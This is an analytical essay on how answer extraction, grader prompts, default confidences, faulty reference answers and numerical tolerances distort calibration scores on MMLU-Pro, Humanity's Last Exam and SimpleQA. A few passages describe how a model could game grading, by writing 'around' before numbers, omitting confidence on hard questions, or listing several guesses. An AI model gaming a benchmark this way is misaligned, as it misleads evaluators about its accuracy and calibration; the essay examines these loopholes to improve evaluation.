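MMLU-Pro's script picks an option at random if it cannot extract an answer. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says the script first tries two patterns, "answer is" and "Answer:". In *Ollama-MMLU-Pro*, an adaptation of the script, the developer chigkim confirms that the original counts lucky guesses in the score.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe a further step in the evaluation code that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J as the answer. This step makes pure guesses rarer, but the letter can be almost as arbitrary as a guess. For example, a response that ends "I am not sure" would count as a choice of option I.

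The effect of random guessing is easy to calculate. Let *f* be the share of responses that the script cannot read, *u* the share of those that are actually right, and *k* the number of options. Then, on average,

$$\text{true accuracy} - \text{measured accuracy} = f\left(u - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With ten options, guessing adds only 0.1 percentage points to the score for every 1% of responses that the script cannot read. If those responses are blank, *u* is 0 and guessing raises the score above the true accuracy. A model that returned only blank responses would score about 10%.

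Nowak and colleagues provide realistic failure rates. They ran 13 models on MMLU-Pro with patterns adapted from the original script, though their prompt asked for the text of the option instead of its letter. The table below takes the share of responses that their first two patterns missed and assumes that every model is right 70% of the time, on readable and unreadable responses alike, and states 70% confidence in every answer. The true calibration error is then zero, and the last two columns are calculated:

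| Model | Missed by first two patterns | Apparent overconfidence with random guesses | Apparent overconfidence if missed answers score zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 25.3% | 15.2 points | 17.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.5% | 8.1 points | 9.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8% | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.4% | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |

Random guessing also makes a model look most overconfident in the answers it is surest of. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidence *p* in a group of answers, and the script fails to read a share *f* of each group and guesses among the *k* options instead. The measured accuracy is then (1 − *f*)*p* + *f*/*k*. At the highest failure rate in the table, answers with 95% confidence would appear overconfident by about 22 points, and answers with 30% confidence by about 5.

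*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual knowledge test, follows the more usual practice of scoring unreadable answers as zero, which at least avoids rewarding blank responses. It does this under both a strict rule, which requires a letter inside a special tag, and a softer rule with several fallbacks.

TIGER-AI-Lab, which developed *MMLU-Pro*, says on the benchmark's code page that different extraction methods have a "minor impact on the results". That fits most of the models in *ABCD*, where the first extraction pattern usually caught over 95% of responses. The two DeepSeek models were the clear exceptions, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces.

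Even small failure rates can matter when the leading models' scores are close. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) results page listed Claude Fable 5.1 in first place on September 1, 2026, with 92.38%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 91.59%. If a script guessed at random when it couldn't read a response, and this happened for 1% of responses, a model this accurate would lose about 0.8 points, roughly the size of that lead.

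### Separating the model's error from the reader's

Calibration error can come from the model or from how its answer is read. One way to separate the two is to keep the model and questions fixed and change only the reading method. For Gemma 3 4B, switching tokens removed 5.7 of the 7.4 points of calibration error, so those 5.7 points came from the reading method. For the instruction-tuned version, the error stayed at about 20 points, so the choice of token cannot explain it.

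Müller and colleagues found that models asked to state a confidence used a small set of values, mostly high ones. Grading errors cannot produce that pattern, because the model states its confidence before anyone grades its answer.

A harness can at least report how much uncertainty unreadable responses create. If it can't read a share *f* of the responses but reads the rest correctly, and a share *c* of the rest are right, true accuracy lies between (1 − *f*)*c* and (1 − *f*)*c* + *f*. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore uncertain by *f*, which is about 25 points for the first model in the table above and 1.4 points for the last. chigkim's version of the script reports the number of random guesses and a score without them. That score covers only readable responses, so it will be too high if models break the format mainly on hard questions.

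Nowak and colleagues built 1,000 questions out of random words and randomly marked one of four options as "correct", so that no model could know the answers. When they put the correct option in the same position in the test question and in the worked examples before it, some models scored above 95%. The harness had read their letters correctly, but the models had followed the pattern in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the option, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%, which is chance. On a real test, a model's confidence in a letter could also come partly from the layout of the prompt.

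## Humanity's Last Exam: one prompt extracts the answer, the confidence and the grade

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in 2025. Unlike the Open LLM Leaderboard, the benchmark collects a stated confidence with each answer and reports a calibration error next to each model's accuracy.

Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, with a $500,000 prize pool as an incentive. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short answer. The organizers chose questions that leading models had failed, so early accuracies were very low. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% with a calibration error of 89 points, and its o3-mini scored 13.4% with an error of 80 points.

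### Four fields from one response

The exam prompts the model to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A model grader, o3-mini, then reads the question, the whole response and the reference answer. It fills in four fields: the final answer it found in the response, its reasoning about whether that answer matches, a verdict of yes or no, and the confidence. If the response contains no exact final answer, the grader writes "None".

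The prompt forbids the grader to solve the problem or to argue for a different answer. The grader may only decide whether the two answers match, but that can take some mathematics. In the example printed with the prompt, the reference answer is a fraction made of cosines and the model's answer is a fraction made of cotangents. The grader uses two trigonometric identities to show that they are equal, which exact match cannot do.

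The grader's input is the whole response, including the model's stated confidence. If high confidence made the grader more likely to accept wrong answers, the model would look better calibrated than it is. This is only a possibility, but removing the confidence line before grading would easily rule it out.

Two of the prompt's rules directly affect calibration. The grader should accept a numerical answer "within a small margin of error", and it should record a confidence of 100 if the response gives none.

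### How small is a small margin?

The prompt doesn't specify the size of the margin, so the grader has to choose a tolerance for every question. Some benchmarks instead print an accepted range beside each numerical reference answer.

No single percentage tolerance would work for every question. One of the exam's sample questions asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, and only the exact number is right. If a counting problem has the answer 5,040, then 5,039 is wrong even though it is off by only 0.02%. For measured or computed quantities, the reference answer may be rounded. Under the reviewer guidelines printed in the *Humanity's Last Exam* paper, numerical answers should have at most two or three decimals. Suppose the true value is 0.0016 and the contributor rounded it to 0.002. A model's correct answer of 0.0016 would then differ from the reference answer by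 20%.

On Scale's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page, the organizers warn that different graders and prompts may give slightly different results on edge cases, such as "acceptable precision". They ask anyone who runs the exam to document which grader and prompt they used. Before release, the organizers also looked for questions that relied on rounded values and removed or revised some of them.

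The effect on calibration is hard to estimate, though the arithmetic is simple. If two graders disagree on 1% of the responses, always in the same direction, measured accuracy and average overconfidence both shift by 1 point. When Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) tried different model graders on *HyperBrowseComp*, a test of web-browsing agents, total accuracy moved by at most 0.8 points. This is mildly reassuring, but their reference answers are short and unambiguous, and their prompt has no margin-of-error clause, so the comparison measures ordinary disagreement between graders and provides little evidence about tolerance.

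### A blank counts as complete certainty

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which it states 50% confidence in 900 and no confidence in the other 100. In both groups, 40% of the answers are right. If the harness drops the blanks, the root-mean-square calibration error is 10 points, the gap between 50% and 40%. If it records the blanks as 100, their gap is 60 points, and the error more than doubles:

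$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.10^2 + 0.1 \times 0.60^2} \approx 0.212$$

The effect is larger if the blanks come from responses that ended before the model gave an answer. The grader then records "None" as the answer, a verdict of no and a confidence of 100, so a technical failure counts as a wrong answer given with full confidence. If all 100 blanks were of this kind, the error would be 33 points.

The default made little difference to the calibration error of the first models tested on the exam. If a model is right 5% of the time and states 90% confidence, its error is 85 points, and a 10% share of blanks would raise it only to about 86. The same share of blanks matters far more for a model that is otherwise nearly calibrated.

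Two arguments support the default. A user may well take an answer with no hedge as certain, and excluding responses with no stated confidence would let a model improve its calibration score by omitting its confidence on questions it finds hard. Neither argument applies to a response that was cut off partway. A harness could distinguish these from complete responses that omit a confidence by checking whether it found an answer.

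Neither the exam's paper nor its leaderboard page reports how often the confidence is missing. The recorded confidences don't show this either, because a default of 100 looks the same as a stated 100, so someone would have to search the original responses. Counting the responses with no stated confidence and recalculating the calibration error without them would show how much the default matters for each model.

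### Who else uses the rule

Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the UK government, reproduces the grading prompt on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page, including the margin of error and the default confidence of 100. The software can run each question several times and combine the results. According to its change log, until December 2025 it stored the confidence where the combining step did not read it, which made the calibration error unreliable for repeated runs but did not affect accuracy.

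Agent benchmarks have adopted parts of the prompt. The grading prompt of Aji and colleagues keeps the default confidence of 100, but their main results table reports only accuracy and resource use, so the default has no effect there. It could matter in an agent test that reports calibration, because agents have more ways to fail before they write a final line. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean browsing test, shows a dash instead of a score for one model that often produced garbled text or malformed tool requests. Under the exam's rule, a model that failed this way on every response would have an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 100 points.

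*K-BrowseComp* uses the calibration measure from BrowseComp, the English-language browsing test on which it is modelled. The measure is expected calibration error over five groups of equal width, which *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese version, lists as 0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on. Blanks affect this measure less because it does not square the gaps. In the example with 1,000 answers, the default would raise it from 10 points to 15, compared with 21 for the root-mean-square error. Calibration errors from BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam are therefore not on the same scale.

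Other harnesses run the exam without measuring calibration. EvalScope prompts the model for a confidence but lists only accuracy as its metric. The *hle* module from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, labels an empty response "not attempted" and scores it as a failure. OpenJarvis' *hle_judge* checks for an exact match first and calls a model grader only if there isn't one. This saves money and should rarely change the verdict, since the grader would normally pass an answer identical to the reference.

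### How the exam's code groups answers

The organizers took their calibration code from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training image classifiers. An image classifier computes a probability for every prediction, so *PixMix* had no missing confidences to handle. The code sorts the answers by confidence into groups of equal size, as in Hendrycks's earlier paper *AugMix*.

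A parameter called beta sets the group size. *AssertBench* prints a function with the same name as the exam's, describes beta as the number of answers per group, and gives its value as 50. *TCSAlgBench* ran the exam's released code with a beta of 40 on 398 proofs, which makes about ten groups.

In *HLE-Verified*, a corrected version of the exam, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe beta differently, as a "smoothing parameter". They set it to 100 and say that they follow the official code. The term is misleading because the method does not smooth anything, although larger groups do average out more of the chance variation. With a beta of 100, the exam's 2,500 questions form 25 groups.

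Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some calibration error by chance. In a group of 100 answers with 50% confidence, this error is typically about 5 points, so a reported error of 5 on the full exam would be close to perfect.

### Scale's test of o3

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error than earlier models. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, an analysis published by Scale, examined whether o3 had become better at judging its own answers. They kept each model's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100:

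| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

o3's confidences were not significantly better than random ones, and those of the other three models were much worse. The older models were nearly always very confident, whereas o3 spread its confidences almost evenly across the scale. On an exam where most answers are wrong, this even spread alone lowers the calibration error. Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence and saw no strong relationship.

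The exam's organizers interpret high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning confident false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that calibration error measures only how well a model estimates, after answering, the chance that its answer is right. The result for o3 supports this objection. Its calibration error was less than half of o1's, but its confidence was of little use for identifying its wrong answers.

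The wording of the prompt also affected measured calibration. Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where o3 got 96.7% of the answers right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, with a calibration error of 24 points. They then asked the models to explain their confidence as well. o3 did not give the explanations, but it stopped stating confidences below 50%, and its calibration error fell to 9 points. Its accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the 15-point improvement came from the change in how they asked for the confidence.

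On the same test, o1 nearly always stated 100% and had a calibration error of 4 points. Han and colleagues note that some of the apparent mistakes on GSM8K are faults in the reference answers or the grading. If all of o1's apparent mistakes were such faults, its true calibration error would be close to zero.

Their figures for Humanity's Last Exam also suggest that the code may contain an error. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For o1 that difference is 85 points, but the reported error is 83. The reported errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also about 2 points too low, which is more than rounding can explain. If the calculation left out one of the 25 groups but still divided by all 2,500 answers, the error for o1 would come out at about 83 instead of 85. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random confidences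 for o3 should give an error of about 41, and leaving out the most confident group would lower it only to about 38, while the reported error is 36.

The comparison between o3 and random confidences still holds, since both figures come from the same procedure. But the discrepancy makes the missing-confidence rule's effect on the published figures uncertain, even for a known number of blanks. If the code does omit the most confident group, the 100 blanks in the earlier example would drop out of the sum, and the error would be 9.5 points instead of 21.

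### How wrong reference answers entered the exam

A grader can follow its instructions and still reject a right answer if the reference answer is wrong. The exam's selection process made wrong reference answers more likely. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models failed it, and a model grader checked this by comparing the models' answers with the contributor's. A question with a wrong reference answer would nearly always pass this test, however easy the question was.

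The organizers logged about 70,000 attempts, and 13,000 questions went on to human review. If just 2% of the 70,000 had a wrong reference answer and all of these reached review, they would make up about 11% of the 13,000. Reviewers could catch some of them, but the organizers did not expect them to check a full solution if this would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025, Skarlinski, Laurent, Bou and White of FutureHouse, an AI-for-science lab, published an audit concluding that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The organizers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the organizers say is close to FutureHouse's method.

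The organizers argue that one reviewer per question is not enough. In several cases, one expert confirmed the answer from a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions also rest on contributors' own unpublished experiments, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are fair points, but even the organizers' lower estimate, that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public exam, is large. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that was always right and always certain would score 84.6% and appear overconfident by 15.4 points.

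### What corrected questions did to the scores

HLE-Verified provides direct evidence of the effect on calibration. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba had experts check all 2,500 questions with help from several models. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation stored with the answer, which does not affect scores.

One corrected question was about a method for speeding up a language model, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. Models had to give the expected acceptance rate when the draft and target are the same model. The reference answer was that the rate is less than 1, because different routines on a graphics chip give slightly different numbers. In theory, the rate is exactly 1. A model that answered "1" with 95% confidence would have been graded as confidently wrong.

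Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times per question on the text-only part of the exam, before and after the corrections. The revised questions below are those with a change to the question or the reference answer:

| Model | Accuracy gain, all questions | Fall in calibration error, all questions | Accuracy gain, revised questions | Fall in calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
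| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8 | 7 (56 to 49) | 29.9 | 29 (74 to 45) |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 9 (45 to 36) | 38.0 | 35 (63 to 28) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.8 | 9 (55 to 46) | 34.0 | 31 (70 to 39) |
| Grok 4.1 | 9.1 | 10 (73 to 63) | 34.8 | 36 (83 to 47) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 8 (40 to 32) | 30.1 | 32 (59 to 27) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.5 | 10 (56 to 46) | 39.6 | 42 (70 to 28) |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.2 | 9 (66 to 57) | 34.3 | 35 (79 to 44) |

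On the full set, the two changes differ by at most 1.5 points for every model. We would expect roughly this if the models were overconfident throughout and their confidence stayed the same. Each extra point of accuracy would then narrow the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a point, and the root-mean-square error would fall by a similar amount.

However, the models answered the revised questions afresh, and some of the questions had changed, so this was not purely a re-scoring. On questions with a faulty problem statement, average confidence rose by between 1.8 and 11.1 points after the repair, depending on the model. That rise alone would increase overconfidence, so it worked against the gain from better accuracy. Over the full set, average confidence barely changed.

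The corrections may also favour the models. When several strong models all failed a question, the reviewers could send it back to experts for another check. This can find wrong reference answers that lower models' scores, but it is less likely to find wrong ones that match a model's mistake. Models also proposed some of the repairs, though experts made the final decisions. All seven models were more accurate on the revised questions than on the corrected exam as a whole (43% against 29% for Grok 4.1). This may be because many of these questions entered the exam through a faulty reference answer and not because they were hard, but the models' help with the repairs could also have raised their accuracy.

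The text and the results table in *HLE-Verified* give slightly different full-set accuracy gains for two models. The gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 10.8 points in the text and 11.5 in the table, and the gain for Qwen3-Max is 8.9 in the text and 8.2 in the table. The text's figures are more consistent with those for the other models. If only the revised questions affect the total, the full-set gain divided by the gain on those questions should be the same for every model. This ratio is about 26% for the other five models. For DeepSeek it is 27% using the text and 29% using the table, and for Qwen it is 26% and 24%. The table also lists identical original accuracies for Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets, which may be a copying error. None of these discrepancies changes the overall result.

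The experiment is good evidence that faulty questions and reference answers inflated measured overconfidence, by about 7 to 10 points on the full exam. It did not vary the tolerance or the treatment of missing confidences.

### The leaderboard and HLE-Rolling

By autumn 2026, models were doing far better on the exam. The top entry on Scale's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The next two entries were almost equal in accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but had calibration errors of 20 and 51. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed with an accuracy of 46.1% and no calibration error listed.

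Missing confidences are unlikely to explain the difference between 20 and 51. For blanks alone to raise the third entry's error from 20 to 51, almost 90% of its responses would have to lack a confidence, assuming those responses were as accurate as the rest. If every blank was a failed response, about 23% would still have to be blank. The third model is therefore probably much more overconfident than the second. But for two models a few points apart, blanks and grading errors could easily change which one looks better calibrated.

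False rejections also matter more than they did for the first models. If the harness rejects 5% of right answers, measured overconfidence rises by 2.75 points when true accuracy is 55%, but by only 0.15 points when it is 3%.

The organizers maintain a separate version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the limit set by faulty questions in the original. The Center for AI Safety released an update on September 17, 2026, after a year of corrections based on internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

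These changes affect measured calibration in opposite directions. Corrected answers raise accuracy and reduce apparent overconfidence, as they did in HLE-Verified. Harder questions lower accuracy and increase a model's overconfidence unless its confidence also falls. An unchanged model's calibration error could therefore differ between the original exam and HLE-Rolling, or stay the same because the two effects cancel out. To separate the effects, researchers could compare scores on the questions both versions share and report results for corrected and replaced questions separately.

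## SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: how close a number must be

Humanity's Last Exam leaves the size of an acceptable "small margin of error" up to its grader. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, gives the grader an explicit rule for numbers. A later version from Google, SimpleQA Verified, adds an accepted range to many of the reference answers. Neither SimpleQA benchmark gives the model the tolerance, so the model has to state a confidence without being told how close its answer must be.

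SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. About a third of the answers are dates, a quarter are people and 15% are numbers.

### Three grades and two measures of calibration

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines three grades that a model grader can give a response. A correct response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A response that neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted.

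The grader seems reliable on ordinary answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each category, and disagreed with two grades. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers incorrect, but 15 of those were right. If all the answers it accepted were right, it wrongly rejected about 1.6% of the right answers. This rate may be higher for models, which write longer and less predictable answers than people do.

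SimpleQA measures calibration in two ways. First, it asks the model for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, then compares the stated confidence with the share of correct answers in each of 15 confidence ranges of equal width. Second, it asks the model the same question 100 times and uses the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. It then makes the same comparison in 30 groups with equal numbers of questions.

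On the first measure, all the OpenAI models tested were overconfident. On the second, o1-preview's answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy. Wei and colleagues plotted both results but did not report an overall calibration error.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) measured stated confidence with a similar prompt and a model grader that used the same three grades. GPT-4o answered 35% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and had an expected calibration error of 45 points. The other eight models had errors between 61 and 81 points. A grader with a false-rejection rate of a few percent could account for only a small part of errors this large, so most of the overconfidence must come from the models.

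### The same answer written in two ways

To count how often each answer recurred among the 100 responses, Wei and colleagues grouped the responses by string match, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) confirms. Answers with the same meaning but different text therefore counted as different.

One SimpleQA question asks for the date a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold, and the reference answer is October 23, 2018. Suppose a model writes "October 23, 2018" in 50 attempts, "23 October 2018" in 30 and a wrong date in 20. It gave the right date 80 times, but string matching counts the two formats as different answers and puts its confidence at 50%. The grader still marks the most common answer correct, so the model looks less confident than it is.

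Splitting can also change which answer the harness grades. If the model writes the right date one way in 35 attempts and another way in 25, and gives the wrong date in 40, it is right in 60 of 100 attempts. But the wrong date is the most common string, so the harness records an incorrect answer with 40% confidence.

When splitting doesn't change the graded answer, it can only lower measured confidence. If string matching split many of o1-preview's answers, the model's true consistency was higher than the plotted frequencies, and it was more overconfident than the plot suggests. The effect may be small, because the prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed field and a model often writes dates the same way each time. Wei and colleagues did not compare string matching with grouping by meaning, which researchers who study uncertainty methods often use instead.

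### A tolerance that depends on rounding

The original grading prompt requires a number to be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference answer. In its example, the reference answer is 120k citations. The prompt accepts 115k and 124k, which both round to 120k, and rejects 113k and 100k. The tolerance is half a unit in the last significant digit, or about 4% here.

If the reference answer is 8,282, the same rule gives a tolerance of half a unit, or 0.006%. The tolerance therefore depends on the precision of the reference answer, which may have little to do with how much precision anyone needs.

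Trailing zeros make the rule ambiguous. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered 180. That answer is right if 200 has one significant figure, because 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if 200 has three.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that the grader was inconsistent on approximate answers like this one. They graded each response ten times, using a setting that makes the grader's output more random, and read the responses on which its verdicts differed most. That setting exaggerates how unstable the grader would be in normal use, but it is a good way to find unclear rules.

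The prompt also contradicts its own rule in another example, where the grader is supposed to accept 1.75 metres for a person's height although the reference answer is 1.73.

### Ranges in the reference answer

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Haas and colleagues removed the instruction about significant figures and wrote the accepted range into the reference answer instead. The reference answer of 8,282, for example, became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". They chose the margin by the type of number:

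| Type of number | Margin | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, codes and faulty data | no range | 16 | 8% |
| Counts up to 50, and other exact quantities | exact | 89 | 44% |
| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 84 | 42% |
| Large quantities, generally above 10,000 | about 5% | 12 | 6% |

Just under half of these answers have any margin, and for small counts the margin may make no difference. A 1% margin around a count of 60 runs from 59.4 to 60.6, which contains no other whole number.

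The new ranges are sometimes narrower than the old tolerance. In the revised prompt, the range for the 120k example is 118k to 122k, so 115k and 124k, which the old prompt accepted, now fail. This range is also narrower than the table's 5% margin, which would run from 114k to 126k. Cannon's 180 stars would also fail under a 1% margin around 200.

A percentage tolerance makes little sense for some quantities. The table puts coordinates in the 1% group, but 1% of a longitude grows with distance from the Greenwich meridian. For Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, it would be about 36 kilometres. Haas and colleagues instead used a narrower range for the city's longitude, from about 1.6 kilometres west of the reference point to about 3 kilometres east.

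Before adding the ranges, SimpleQA Verified removed numerical questions whose sources disagreed with the reference answer by more than 5%. A question could therefore remain even if one of its sources differed from the reference answer by 3%. If that question's margin were only 1%, a model that learned the number from that source would be marked wrong.

### What the ranges did to the scores

Haas and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With the ranges, the F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions then in the set. They then removed 73 of the easier questions and the score fell to 55.6, so the final benchmark does not show this gain.

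Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F1 nearly equals its accuracy. A gain of 1.9 points on 1,073 questions is about 20 more correct answers. If all of them came from the roughly 200 numerical questions, accuracy on those questions rose by about 10 points. If all of them came from the 96 questions with a margin, accuracy on those rose by about 21 points.

SimpleQA Verified does not collect confidence ratings, so the effect of its ranges on calibration has to be estimated from an assumed confidence. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had stated 80% confidence in every answer, the ranges would have reduced its measured overconfidence by about 2 points over the whole test and by about 10 points on the numerical questions. An overall calibration figure can therefore hide a large grading effect on one type of answer.

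This is moderate evidence, from one model. Haas and colleagues do not say whether they graded the same responses under both rules, and scores also vary between runs. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* page reports an F1 of 15.2 for its run of GPT-5 nano, compared with 14.4 in the original paper. The 1.9-point gain is larger than that 0.8-point difference, but not by much.

Results by question type do not clearly show that strict number grading causes the overconfidence measured on the original SimpleQA. Chhikara found that GPT-4o had a calibration error of 53 points on numerical questions, its highest for any type, compared with 41 on dates. But averaged over the nine models, the error was 72 points for both types.

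### Edinburgh Castle and false precision

Haas and colleagues print four answers that the old grader marked incorrect and the new one marked correct:

| Question | Reference answer and range | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Volunteers serving in 2019 | 8,282 (8,199 to 8,365) | 8,333 | 0.6% |
| Exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 | 2,111,578 (2,006,000 to 2,217,157) | 2,111,532 | 0.002% |
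| P. N. Bhagwati's time as Chief Justice of India | 1 year, 161 days (160 to 162 days) | 1 year, 162 days | 1 day |
| Length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour | 105 km (103 to 107 km) | 103 km | 1.9% |

The third answer is the most likely to be right. Bhagwati served from July 12, 1985, to December 20, 1986, which is one year and 161 days, or 162 if you count both the first day and the last. The old verdict was a false rejection caused by a counting convention.

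The Edinburgh Castle answer is harder to defend. The question asks for the exact number, and the model gave a seven-digit figure that it attributed to official statistics. The figure is off by 46. That doesn't matter for most purposes, but the figure is wrong as an exact number, and it would be an error to report it as the official count.

The range would also accept a far worse answer, such as an invented figure of 2,050,317 attributed to the same official statistics. It would accept "2.1 million" too, which is true as a rounded figure. The grader gives all three answers the same mark, although only the last is honest about its precision.

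The same thing can happen with details around the number. The model that answered 103 km explained that extreme heat had shortened the race. Under the revised prompt, the grader looks only at the direct answer and ignores additional information unless it contradicts the reference answer, so an invented explanation would not affect the grade.

If the model had stated 95% confidence in its exact figure for Edinburgh Castle, the old rule would have counted this as a confident error and the new rule as a confident success. The old grade fits the wording of the question better, but the new one is more useful for someone who only wants to know roughly how many people visit the castle. A benchmark could report both by grading each stored answer once for an exact match and once against the range.

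### The right confidence for each tolerance

Suppose a model is asked for a number it knows only roughly. Its belief about the true value is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Its best answer is 100. If the harness accepts answers within a distance *t* of the true value *X*, the chance that 100 is right is

$$P(|X - 100| \le t) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{10}\right) - 1$$

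where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The last column of the table shows what happens if the model assumes a tolerance of 10 and therefore states 68%:

| Tolerance | Right confidence | Measured overconfidence at a stated 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact whole number (0.5) | 4% | 64 points |
| 1 | 8% | 60 points |
| 5 | 38% | 30 points |
| 10 | 68% | 0 points |

The belief and the answer are the same in every row, so if the belief is well calibrated, the measured overconfidence comes entirely from a wrong assumption about the tolerance. A model that states 8% based on an assumed tolerance of 1 would instead appear underconfident by 60 points if the harness used a tolerance of 10.

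The margins in SimpleQA Verified create a jump of this kind near 10,000. Suppose a model's uncertainty is always 10% of the value. Its correct confidence is then about 8% just below 10,000, where the margin is about 1%, and 38% just above, where the margin is about 5%. A model without information about the margins would have no basis for reporting such different confidences for 9,000 and 11,000.

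Neither benchmark's prompt includes the tolerance. SimpleQA's calibration prompt contains only the question and a request for a best guess and a confidence. In SimpleQA Verified, the range is part of the reference answer, which only the grader sees. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a version that adds an instruction to each question, but that instruction only encourages the model to guess. Adding "Your answer counts as right if it is within 5%" to a numerical question would solve the problem. The prompt must not include a range centred on the reference answer, because that would give the answer away.

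Tolerance also distorts calibration when confidence is measured by how often a model repeats an answer. Suppose the model in the example answers 100 times, each time drawing a whole number from its probability distribution. Its most common answer will usually appear fewer than ten times, giving a measured confidence below 10%, but with a tolerance of 5 that answer has roughly a one-in-three chance of being right. The model would look strongly underconfident because string matching counts 99 and 101 as different answers, while the grader would accept either if the true value were 100. A fair comparison would require the harness to group sampled numbers using the grader's tolerance.

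### Hedged and approximate answers

Under both versions of the grading prompt, "100k" counts as incorrect when the reference answer is 120k, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because, according to the prompts, it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. "More than 50k" also counts as not attempted, although it is true.

A model can therefore benefit from writing "around" before every number. SimpleQA permits hedging as long as the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, so "around 120k" should still be graded correct. The model would lose nothing when its number is right and would avoid an incorrect grade when it is wrong.

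The effect on calibration depends on what the harness does with answers it grades as not attempted. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a number, each at 60% confidence, and 40 are right, so it is overconfident by 20 points. If it adds "around" to 20 of the wrong answers and the harness drops these from the calibration sample, 40 of the remaining 80 are right and measured overconfidence falls to 10 points. If all 60 wrong answers include "around", only right answers remain, and the model looks underconfident by 40 points. Grading "not attempted" answers as wrong would avoid this, but it would also penalize a model that honestly declines to answer, unless that model states a confidence of zero.

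The two prompts differ on lists of guesses. The original prompt marks a response incorrect if it offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters and only one pair is right. The revised prompt marks a similar response as not attempted, but if the model eventually commits to one pair, the grader judges that pair. Haas and colleagues wanted to stop models from gaining by listing guesses in the hope that one was right. Their rule achieves this, but it also moves some failures out of the incorrect category, and so out of any calibration figure based only on attempted answers.

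The number of answers in the third category depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A calibration figure based on attempted answers would cover fewer than a fifth of the questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly all of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

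Epoch AI measures only accuracy. In a calibration test, telling models to guess would make the samples comparable, but researchers would need to check whether the instruction also changes the models' stated confidence.

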